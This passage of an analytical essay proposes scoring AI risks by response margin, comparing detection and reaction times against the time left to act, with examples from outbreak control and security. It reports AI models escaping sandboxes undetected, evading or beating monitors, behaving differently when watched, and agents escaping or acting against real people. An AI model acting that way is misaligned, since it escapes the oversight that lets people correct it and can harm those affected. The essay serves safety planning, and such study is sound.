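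The scale is useful for deciding when an agent needs permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at 998,481 actions by agents using its models and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. A model made these judgments, and some of the actions may have been tests. Still, a company that required approval for irreversible actions would review about 8,000 of these actions instead of nearly a million.

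The classes are less reliable than they look. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help rate 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, also with AI help. Only 75 of Sufi's 148 ratings matched the originals, and 67 were higher. Some of the disagreement came from unclear assumptions, such as who would carry out the recovery.

The same action can also be reversible on one computer and permanent on another. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from an ordinary text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text from a more elaborate editor.

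Another of their experiments shows why reversibility depends on time. An agent changed a file, a colleague then edited the same file, and a recovery program restored the version from before the agent's change. This erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A more careful program could remove the agent's change and keep the colleague's, but only if the two changes were in different paragraphs. A mistake that is easy to undo after a minute may therefore be hard to undo after a day, once other people have built on it. Waghmare and Sufi's records can include how long an undo remains available, but the five classes don't depend on whether anyone would notice the mistake in that time.

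*POLAR* (2026) comes closer to scoring a window. It gives an action a numerical weight for reversibility. An action that is reversible only within some limit gets its full weight while the limit holds and zero afterward. For example, a hotel booking with free cancellation until Friday could get full weight on Thursday and none on Saturday. An action with external side effects gets zero. *Revisable by Design* (2026) instead gives a whole task a reversibility ratio from 0 to 1, which depends on the agent's tools and is known before the agent starts. The ratio could help a company choose between two ways of doing a job, but it doesn't show which action would be permanent.

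*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) combines reversibility with other properties in a scale from L0 (no harm) to L6 (a chain of increasingly harmful actions). A reversible action that affects only the user is L2, and an irreversible one is L3. Anything that reaches another person or shared data is at least L4, whether or not it is reversible. A mistaken calendar invitation that the agent could withdraw may therefore rank above the permanent loss of the user's only copy of a manuscript. This order may be sensible for judging attacks, but it would be a poor guide to where a faster response would help.

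*AURA-Eval* rates reversibility separately from oversight, meaning the extent to which someone can intercept an action before it takes effect. Oversight can also change what the agent does. When the researchers removed oversight from scenarios that AI models had handled safely, the models acted unsafely in 45 of 86 cases. A company that stops approving actions beforehand and relies on fixing mistakes quickly afterward may therefore have more mistakes to fix.

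### The climate emergency formula

Climate scientists have proposed a way to include time as a ratio. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, define an emergency as risk multiplied by urgency:

E = p × D × τ / T

Here *p* is the probability of the event and *D* is the damage it would do. The reaction time to an alert is τ, and *T* is the time left to avoid a bad outcome. When τ/T is greater than 1, they write, "we have lost control". If an alarm sounds at onset, τ/T is the reciprocal of the response margin.

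Lenton and colleagues used the formula to argue that the world faces a climate emergency. They thought the time left to prevent tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, might already be close to zero, while reaching net zero emissions would take at least 30 years. They also warned that the world might already be committed to about 10 meters of sea-level rise. At 1.5°C of warming, that rise could take 10,000 years, so a harm can become unavoidable thousands of years before it is complete.

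The formula clearly shows why a slow reaction makes a danger worse, but it has several problems as a score. It leaves out detection, because τ starts at the alert. A danger that people notice after a month gets the same score as one they notice immediately if they have the same amount of time to act after the alert.

E also grows without limit as the time left approaches zero. Suppose a danger has a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of damage, so its expected damage is 10 if nobody responds. If responding takes six hours and only half an hour is left, E is 120. But the response can't do worse than fail completely, so the expected damage is still only 10.

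Multiplying expected loss by the ratio of time needed to time available can push trivial problems to the top of a list. Suppose a software glitch has a 50% chance of costing a shop $100 within one second, and staff need an hour to react. Its score, E, is 0.5 × $100 × 3,600, or $180,000. Suppose the same shop also faces a 1% chance of a $10 million fraud, and staff have two hours to stop it but need only one. The fraud's score is 0.01 × $10 million × 0.5, or $50,000.

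Finally, the formula lowers the risk score for improvements that make no difference. If only an hour is left, cutting the reaction time from ten hours to five hours halves E, but the response still comes four hours too late. The ratio would work better as a test of whether a response can arrive in time than as a multiplier of the risk.

Lenton and colleagues wrote that even if tipping has become unavoidable, people may still be able to slow the damage. The 10 meters of sea-level rise could arrive in less than 1,000 years if warming exceeds 2°C. An analyst would have to treat slowing the rise as a separate goal from preventing tipping, with its own window for response.

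### The chance of responding in time

The probability approach starts from the same comparison of times but allows for their uncertainty. Let *q* be the probability that the response comes in time:

q = P(detection time + reaction time < window)

If *p* is the chance of onset, then

expected harm = p × [q × harm if stopped + (1 − q) × harm if not stopped].

Some harm remains even when the response comes in time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that stopping the source of a problem can leave its earlier effects in place. For example, if engineers shut down an AI agent before it reaches a company's customer records, the company still has to replace the passwords the agent has already stolen.

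Nuclear regulators already estimate this kind of probability. In *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024) asked experts, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), how to estimate the time an operator needs and the time available, to find the probability that the time needed is longer (1 − *q*). In one NRC example, the time needed follows a bell curve and the time available is fixed at 60 seconds. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) gives guidance on estimating a range for both times.

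For a simple AI example, suppose a company's monitoring has the same chance of catching an intrusion in every hour, about 4%. Detection then takes 24 hours on average and follows what statisticians call an exponential distribution. Reaction always takes six hours. To respond in time, the company must detect the intrusion at least six hours before the window closes, so

q = 1 − e^(−(window − 6)/24).

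With a 72-hour window, the company has 66 hours to detect the intrusion, and *q* is about 0.94. With an eight-hour window, it has two hours, and *q* is about 0.08.

Suppose the intrusion has a 1% chance of starting and does 10 units of harm if the company stops it in time and 1,000 if it doesn't. The expected harm is

- 0.01 × (0.936 × 10 + 0.064 × 1,000) = 0.73 with the 72-hour window
- 0.01 × (0.080 × 10 + 0.920 × 1,000) = 9.2 with the 8-hour window.

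The second danger does more than 12 times as much expected harm, although its chance of onset and worst outcome are the same.

The calculation can also help the company decide what to improve:

| Change | Expected harm, 72-hour window | Expected harm, 8-hour window |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.73 | 9.2 |
| Halve the average detection time to 12 hours | 0.14 | 8.5 |
| Cut reaction time from 6 hours to 1 | 0.61 | 7.5 |
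| Halve the chance of onset | 0.37 | 4.6 |

Better detection helps most by far against the slower intrusion, because it removes most of the cases where the company would notice too late. Against the faster intrusion, prevention helps most, and reacting faster helps more than detecting faster. In a multiplied score, a better detection rank would lower the scores of both intrusions by the same factor.

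The window can be uncertain too. Suh (2021) argues that a single best estimate of the time limit is not enough for severe nuclear accidents, because nobody knows exactly how the accident will develop. The same applies here. If the window is equally likely to be eight hours or 136 hours, its average is still 72 hours, but *q* falls to 0.54 and the expected harm rises to 4.7, more than six times the figure for a window of exactly 72 hours. The extra time in the long window helps little, because the company would almost certainly respond in time anyway, but a window of eight hours gives it almost no chance.

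A response can also arrive in time and fail. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) includes this possibility in its estimate of severity:

severity = magnitude × (1 − chance of detecting in time × chance of fixing the problem once detected)

By the same reasoning, the expected harm from the 72-hour intrusion would rise from 0.73 to about 1.7 if a timely response failed one time in ten. According to the paper, the chance of recovery tends to fall when the possible damage is greatest, because a capable attacker deletes logs and tries to finish before anyone can intervene.

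The same paper shows how the chance of onset grows with the number of steps an agent takes. If each step has a chance *h* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With a 0.1% chance per step, this is 9.5% after 100 steps and 18.1% after 200. (The paper describes the growth as faster than proportional, but under this formula, doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the chance.) A company that reviews its agents half as often therefore nearly doubles the chance that something has gone wrong by each review, and it may also take longer to find out.

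### A rule for an ordinary matrix

Few organizations have the data to estimate *q* for every danger on a list. The rule proposed here is a rough substitute that works with an existing matrix. No standard or company uses it, and the boundaries between its bands are a matter of judgment. The rule assumes that each likelihood category is about ten times as likely as the one below it.

1. Rate the likelihood of the onset, not of the final harm.
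2. Rate the severity twice, once assuming that the response fails and once assuming that it works.
3. Choose a specific response, estimate the window and the average detection and reaction times, and calculate the response margin.
4. Use the margin to decide whether the response lowers the likelihood of the full harm:

| Response margin | Credit for detection and response | What the organization should do |
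|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None | Prevent the onset or install a safeguard that needs no response |
| From 1 to just under 2 | None | Practice the response and find ways to save time |
| 2 or more | Lower the likelihood of the full harm by one category | Check the times again whenever the system changes |

5. Add a separate mark, "permanent", if nobody could undo the harm after the window closes.

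The danger's final rating is the higher of two matrix cells, one for the full harm and one for the harm that remains if the response works. The second cell uses the likelihood that an incident starts, since a good response doesn't make incidents rarer.

Giving no credit for a margin below 1 follows the practice of engineers and security planners, who don't count an alarm that sounds too late. Under the assumptions of the intrusion example, a margin of exactly 1 gives a 63% chance of responding in time, because some intrusions come to light sooner than average. The rule therefore leaves out some real protection when the margin is just below 1. But even a 63% chance only cuts the probability of the full harm to about a third of what it was, which is less than the tenfold drop between one category and the next.

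At a margin of 2, the chance of responding in time is at least 86% under the same assumptions, and it is 89% in the intrusion example. An 89% chance reduces the probability of the full harm about ninefold, which is close to one category. A margin of 2 matches the rule of thumb that a refinery's safety system should respond within half the available time. The limit of one category resembles the tenfold credit that British regulators allow for an ordinary alarm and an operator's response.

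The "permanent" mark doesn't change the rating, because that would count reversibility twice. It is meant to stop managers from accepting a danger on the grounds that someone can repair the damage later. It also identifies decisions where waiting has option value.

Some dangers need more than one entry. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control over AI as separate risks, although neither speed nor reversibility is among the seven dimensions it uses to describe them. Separate entries would be useful in a matrix too, because a combined entry would need an average response window, which might describe neither risk.

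### Three AI dangers under the rule

The following cases show how the rule can change a ranking. All their figures are assumptions.

In the first scenario, an AI agent breaks into a hospital group's network and, if nobody stops it, publishes patients' records. In the second, a developer publishes an open-weight model without knowing that it is very good at hacking, and criminals use it to attack companies. In the third, a national cancer screening program relies on AI to read its scans, and its doctors slowly lose the skill to read scans themselves. If the AI system then failed, too few doctors could take over.

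| | Agent's intrusion | Open-weight release | Loss of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Cut off the agent | Withdraw the model | Retrain the doctors |
| Window | 72 hours | 1 hour | 36 months |
| Average detection time | 24 hours | 60 days | 48 months |
| Reaction time | 6 hours | 1 day | 24 months |
| Response margin | 2.4 | Less than 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Permanent once the window closes? | Yes | Yes | No |

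Suppose each of the three dangers has a likelihood of 4, meaning a 1 to 10% chance of starting in a year, and a severity of 4 if the response fails. If each step up the severity scale also means about ten times as much harm, adding the two ratings makes sense, much as carmakers' safety levels do. Without credit for a response, each danger scores 8.

Now suppose an assessor subtracts a point when a harm is easy to detect. The intrusion gets no credit, since an hourly check has only a 4% chance of catching it. The other two do, because researchers will almost certainly discover what the published model can do, and the screening program's next review will almost certainly reveal the loss of skill. The proposed rule reverses this order:

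| | Agent's intrusion | Open-weight release | Loss of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with credit for easy detection | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Score under the proposed rule | 7, permanent | 8, permanent | 8 |

The intrusion is hard to catch in any single hour, but the company gets many chances before the window closes. The other two discoveries are nearly certain but come too late. An intrusion stopped in time has a severity of 2, so that cell scores only 6 and doesn't raise the final rating.

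The full calculation supports the new order. With a 3% chance of onset and the same harms as before (10 if stopped and 1,000 if not), the intrusion's expected harm is about 2.2. The other two dangers each have an expected harm of about 30, because responses to them almost never arrive in time.

But the ranking depends on the assumed times. If a more capable agent needed only eight hours to reach the records, the margin would be 0.27 and the intrusion would score 8 like the others. Automating the response might help. *AIR* (2026) tested a system that detects and repairs agents' mistakes while they work. Each check took a small fraction of the agent's running time, and the response usually took about as long as the run itself. But even with an instant response, the hospital group would stop only about 28% of the eight-hour intrusions in time, unless it also detected them sooner.

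The open-weight model's developer can't do much about the one-hour window for a recall, but it can choose a different response. Suppose criminals need ten months to turn the model's ability into large-scale attacks. If likely targets learn of the danger after two months and take another three to fix their systems, the margin is 10/5, or 2. The score falls to 7, although the "permanent" mark stays because the copies still exist. This gives the developer a reason to warn likely targets quickly.

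The screening program could test its doctors every year instead of every four. If detection then took 12 months, the margin would rise from 0.5 to 1, still too low for any credit. Even immediate detection would raise it only to 1.5, because retraining takes 24 of the 36 months. To earn credit, the program would also have to shorten retraining to six months, perhaps by keeping a small group of doctors in practice so that they could teach the rest.

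## Where would the numbers come from, and how could the score mislead?

The times in those three cases were assumptions. An organization that wants a real response margin has to measure how quickly its staff detect and stop a harm, and compare that time with a response window that it may never have seen run out. Staff can test detection and reaction times directly, but the window is mostly a forecast, so it is the least reliable of the three numbers.

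### Testing detection and reaction

Incident logs are the easiest source of detection times, but they omit incidents nobody noticed. In a seeded test, testers secretly plant harmless versions of a dangerous act, such as an AI agent sending a dummy file to an outside computer, and record how long each takes to be detected. Because they know how many acts they planted, they can also count the ones nobody noticed.

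Leaving out missed acts can make detection look much faster than it is. Suppose testers plant 20 such acts on the same day, and staff find 12 of them after six hours on average. A log would show a detection time of six hours. If the other eight are still undiscovered 30 days later, the average for all 20 is at least 291.6 hours.

A seeded test's reliability depends on the quality of its planted cases. AISI checked a monitor that detects cheating by AI models against examples its staff had identified by hand. It treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss other cheating. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in another AISI study, a monitor missed less than 1% of sabotage attempts in standard tests but up to 23% after researchers optimized the attacks.

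Unannounced drills can measure reaction time, as long as some take place at night and on weekends. The clock should run until the agent has actually stopped. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, recommends realistic mock attacks to time both detection and response.

A drill also has to make staff decide whether to stop. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had a working alert and still let the test run continue. If every drill is an emergency, staff learn that the right answer is always to stop. Mixing in harmless activity that looks suspicious makes them judge each case, and it shows how often they would stop useful work unnecessarily.

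As with carmakers' tests of drivers, a short run of successful drills proves little.

### Estimating the window

Analysts can't let a catastrophe happen to see when it becomes irreversible, so they have to work from a threat model, a step-by-step description of how the harm would happen, and estimate how long the steps up to the point of no return would take. Some steps can be timed in tests. For example, testers could run an AI agent in a copy of a company's network and measure how long it takes to reach the backups. For other steps, such as criminals organizing an attack, analysts have to rely on expert judgment.

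Experts can foresee a trend but misjudge its speed. In a May 2026 report that drew on 25 expert interviews, AISI warned that AI systems might become harder to oversee (summarized in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) had found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

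A good estimate can also go out of date. Often one criminal group breaks into a network and hands its access to another, which might then lock the victim's files for ransom. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A company that took four hours to deal with a break-in had a margin of about 2 for preventing a typical hand-off in 2022. With the same staff and procedures, its margin in 2025 was close to zero.

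A wrong window can change a score under the proposed rule. Suppose there is a risk that an AI agent deletes a developer's backups, scored 4 for both likelihood and severity. Detection takes 10 hours on average and reaction takes two. Experts estimate the window at 30 hours. The last column assumes, as in the earlier intrusion example, that the monitoring has the same chance of catching the agent in every hour.

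| True window | Response margin | Score | Chance that the response comes too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours, as the experts estimated | 2.5 | 7 | 6% |
| 20 hours | 1.67 | 8 | 17% |
| 9 hours | 0.75 | 8 | 50% |

If the window is really 20 hours, the danger should score 8. A developer that deals first with everything scoring 8 or more would put this danger off by mistake, even though it measured its staff's response time correctly. An error in the other direction would do no harm here, because a window of 60 hours also gives a score of 7. An error matters only if it moves the margin across a scoring boundary, so an analyst should calculate the margin for the whole range of plausible windows and see whether the score changes.

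### What outbreak control has learned

Public health officials have more practice than AI developers at timing a response in stages. Under the 7-1-7 target, proposed in 2021, they should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authorities within one day of detection, and complete seven early actions, such as laboratory confirmation, within seven days of notification.

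*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the 7-1-7 target to 41 outbreaks and other health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) did the same for 1,435 events in Thailand.

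| Stage | Five countries, 2018–2022 | Thailand, January 2024–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
| Notified within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
| Early response completed within 7 days | 49% | 83% |
| Met all three targets | 27% | 50% |

The five countries chose which events to review, so the two columns can't establish that Thailand is twice as good. But within each column, results can look respectable at every stage even though responses often miss at least one target. Thailand met each target at least 73% of the time, but met all three only half the time.

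The score also depends on when the clock stops. In the five countries, officials began responding within a day of notification in 80% of cases but finished the early actions within a week in only 49%. An AI company that stopped its clock when engineers joined a call would understate how long its response takes.

Timing each stage separately helps find the cause of a delay. In Thailand, the most common obstacle to detection was that patients waited to seek care, which a faster laboratory would not fix. In Nigeria, where money was the obstacle, a flexible fund for early investigations cut the median response time from six days to two, according to Bochner and colleagues.

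Missing dates can make the results very uncertain. Thailand's 50% is 410 of the 827 events with complete dates. The true figure could be anywhere from 29%, if all the other events missed the target, to 71%, if they all met it. People can avoid much of this uncertainty by deciding in advance what to record. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* found usable dates for nine of South Sudan's 25 outbreaks before the country adopted the target and for all nine outbreaks afterward.

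### Why recorded times are often too short

The organizations with the weakest monitoring can appear to have the fastest detection. Shen, AbdelMalik and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection Intervals for Evaluating Event-Based Surveillance System*, measured the time from the earliest genetic evidence of the Omicron coronavirus variant to a visible rise in reported cases in 117 countries. The median was 28 days overall but only 16 days in low-income countries. Those countries did less genetic sequencing, so they probably missed the first infections and dated the onset too late, which made their detection look faster than it was.

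Even in a country with good data, the estimated delay can depend on the method. South Africa's earliest Omicron sample dates from 28 days before the country reported its first case, but a reconstruction of the virus's family tree puts the variant's introduction 11 days before that sample. The delay was therefore 28 days by the first method and 39 by the second.

Computer logs have the same weakness. Mandiant found that intruders who used a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM went undetected for 393 days on average, while companies typically keep logs for 90 days. Some intruders also erase logs. A company that has lost its early logs can't tell when the break-in began. If it counts from the oldest surviving trace, it will report a detection time of three months instead of 13.

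Averages and medians can hide the slowest cases. Across all of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, the median time an intruder went undetected was 14 days, but for espionage it was 122 days. A developer worried about spies stealing its model would underestimate this time by a factor of almost nine if it used the overall median.

Suppose a company finds nine intruders after one day each and a tenth after 91 days. The median detection time is one day and the average is 10, but the tenth intruder accounts for 91% of the total time intruders spent inside. Brooker (2026) similarly notes that customers are more likely to run into a long service outage than a short one, so the company's average outage length understates what they experience. The average detection time also depends heavily on whether the company has found the tenth intruder. With a window of 12 days and almost no reaction time, the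 response margin is 1.2 if it has and 12 if it hasn't.

This also makes trends hard to read. *MTTR* (2024) simulated monthly averages of 25 incidents each. All the incidents were drawn from the same distribution, yet the chart seemed to show steady improvement from the third month to the eighth and a sharp decline in the twelfth. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, also used simulations and concluded that average recovery times are poorly suited to making decisions or judging trends. A developer should therefore publish its slowest times along with the average, and be cautious about crediting a new monitoring tool for one good quarter.

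### Models that are harder to monitor

Past detection times are a good guide only if the next AI model is as easy to catch as the last one. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

A Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The figure for the best earlier model tested was about six minutes. If a model can do that much without writing, a monitor that reads its written reasoning has less evidence to use.

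AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The test used a pre-release version of the model without its usual safeguards. The model often refused to try, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The test therefore doesn't show how often models evade monitors in ordinary use, but a change of that size would considerably affect a response margin.

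Suppose a monitor catches most escapes within an hour, and a weekly audit finds the rest after 84 hours on average. If the monitor misses 15% of escapes, the average detection time is about 13 hours. If it misses 45% after the company switches to a new model, the average rises to about 38 hours. With a 72-hour window and a six-hour reaction time, the margin falls from 3.7 to 1.6, and the company loses its credit under the proposed rule. The median detection time is still one hour, so a manager who looked only at the median would miss the change.

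Detection time depends on the model as well as the monitor, so a developer has to repeat its seeded tests for each new model. Even then the tests may mislead, since AISI found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

### Flattering claims and false alarms

A lower score can save a developer money or let it release a model sooner, so the developer has a reason to report short times. It could do this without lying by holding drills on weekday mornings, choosing a late point of no return, or starting the clock at the alert instead of the onset. OpenAI's response in July 2026, for example, took hours counted from the alert but more than a week counted from the agents' escape.

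Outbreak control has a milder version of this problem. In the five-country study, the officials responsible for responding to the outbreaks also supplied the dates. Bochner and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced "desirability bias", the tendency to give answers that make one look good. They recommend strict definitions for each date, which would also remove much of a developer's room for choice.

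The score could also push developers toward automatic shutdown, because a machine reacts faster than a committee. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day, one of which is harmful, and its monitor wrongly stops 0.1% of the harmless ones. The monitor would stop about 100 harmless tasks for every harmful one. If each mistake took up half an hour of someone's time, the company would lose 50 hours of work a day, and its engineers would soon ask for a less sensitive monitor.

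Larger stops are more disruptive. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest tests of that kind. It could resume most of its testing only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was probably justified, but few companies would accept a delay of several weeks after a false alarm.

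A developer can make false alarms a minor nuisance by automating only the first step of the response. When the monitor raises an alert, the system could block the agent from deleting backups or sending files outside the company until a person decides what to do, while letting its other work continue. The fast reaction time would then apply only to the harms that the block prevents.

### Safeguards for the score

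A developer should calculate the margin from its longest estimates for detection and reaction and its shortest estimate for the window. In the backup example, suppose detection takes 6 to 14 hours, reaction takes 1 to 4, and the window is 20 to 40. The central estimates gave a margin of 2.5, but the cautious ones give 20/(14 + 4), or about 1.1, which earns no credit.

Assuming all three bad extremes at once can be too cautious. If each had a 10% chance and the three were unrelated, they would occur together in only one case in a thousand. But they are probably related, because a more capable agent may both work faster and hide better. A reasonable compromise is to use the cautious figures when deciding whether a response earns credit, and the best estimates when calculating expected harm.

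A response should also count toward the score only if staff have drilled it, and it should stop counting when the developer adopts a new model or changes its monitoring. Otherwise, a developer could claim a one-hour shutdown that nobody has ever carried out.

Outsiders should check the times. They could choose the dates of the drills, plant some of the test cases and compare a random sample of incidents with the original logs. In Thailand, eight specialists checked the data on every event in the study.

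AI developers have allowed some outside checking. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared models and other information. METR used these and its own tests to judge whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Such reviews can find problems. For example, METR's October 2026 review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring (also covered in WPS News' *AI Catastrophe Watch*, 2026). But a reviewer who depends on the developer for access may see only what the developer is willing to share.

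### How to test whether the score improves rankings

None of these safeguards would show that adding response time improves the ranking. For 7-1-7, Bochner and colleagues proposed checking whether different people assign the same times to the same event, and whether faster responses lead to less illness and death. Both checks would also suit AI.

The second check is needed because speed doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies* found that in 2018 Uganda detected and reported outbreaks faster than the World Health Organization's African region as a whole, but its outbreaks lasted longer. Different definitions of when an outbreak ends may explain part of the difference in duration.

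In a study for AI, several companies could each list dangers that testers can safely simulate, and agree on how likely each one is to begin. Researchers would randomly assign teams to rank the dangers with an ordinary matrix, with the proposed rule, or with an ordinary matrix after spending the same extra time discussing the response. Testers who haven't seen the rankings would then stage each danger without warning in a copy of the company's systems, and record how much damage it does before staff stop it. The researchers would rank the dangers by that damage multiplied by the agreed likelihood, and compare this ranking with the teams' rankings.

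Only pairs of dangers that the two methods rank in opposite orders can show which method is better. Suppose the study finds 20 such pairs, with no danger in more than one pair. If the methods were equally good, the proposed rule would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so that result would be fairly strong evidence in its favor, but getting 12 right would be very little evidence.

The third group matters because the benefit might come from the discussion instead of the score. If its rankings were as good as those from the proposed rule, companies could write the expected times beside each likelihood and leave the matrix unchanged. The rule would also fail if teams often put the same danger in different bands, since a company could then pick whichever answer it preferred. Even a good result would apply only to harms that testers can stage, such as data theft or sabotage, and would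 be weak evidence that the rule works for a permanent loss of control over AI.
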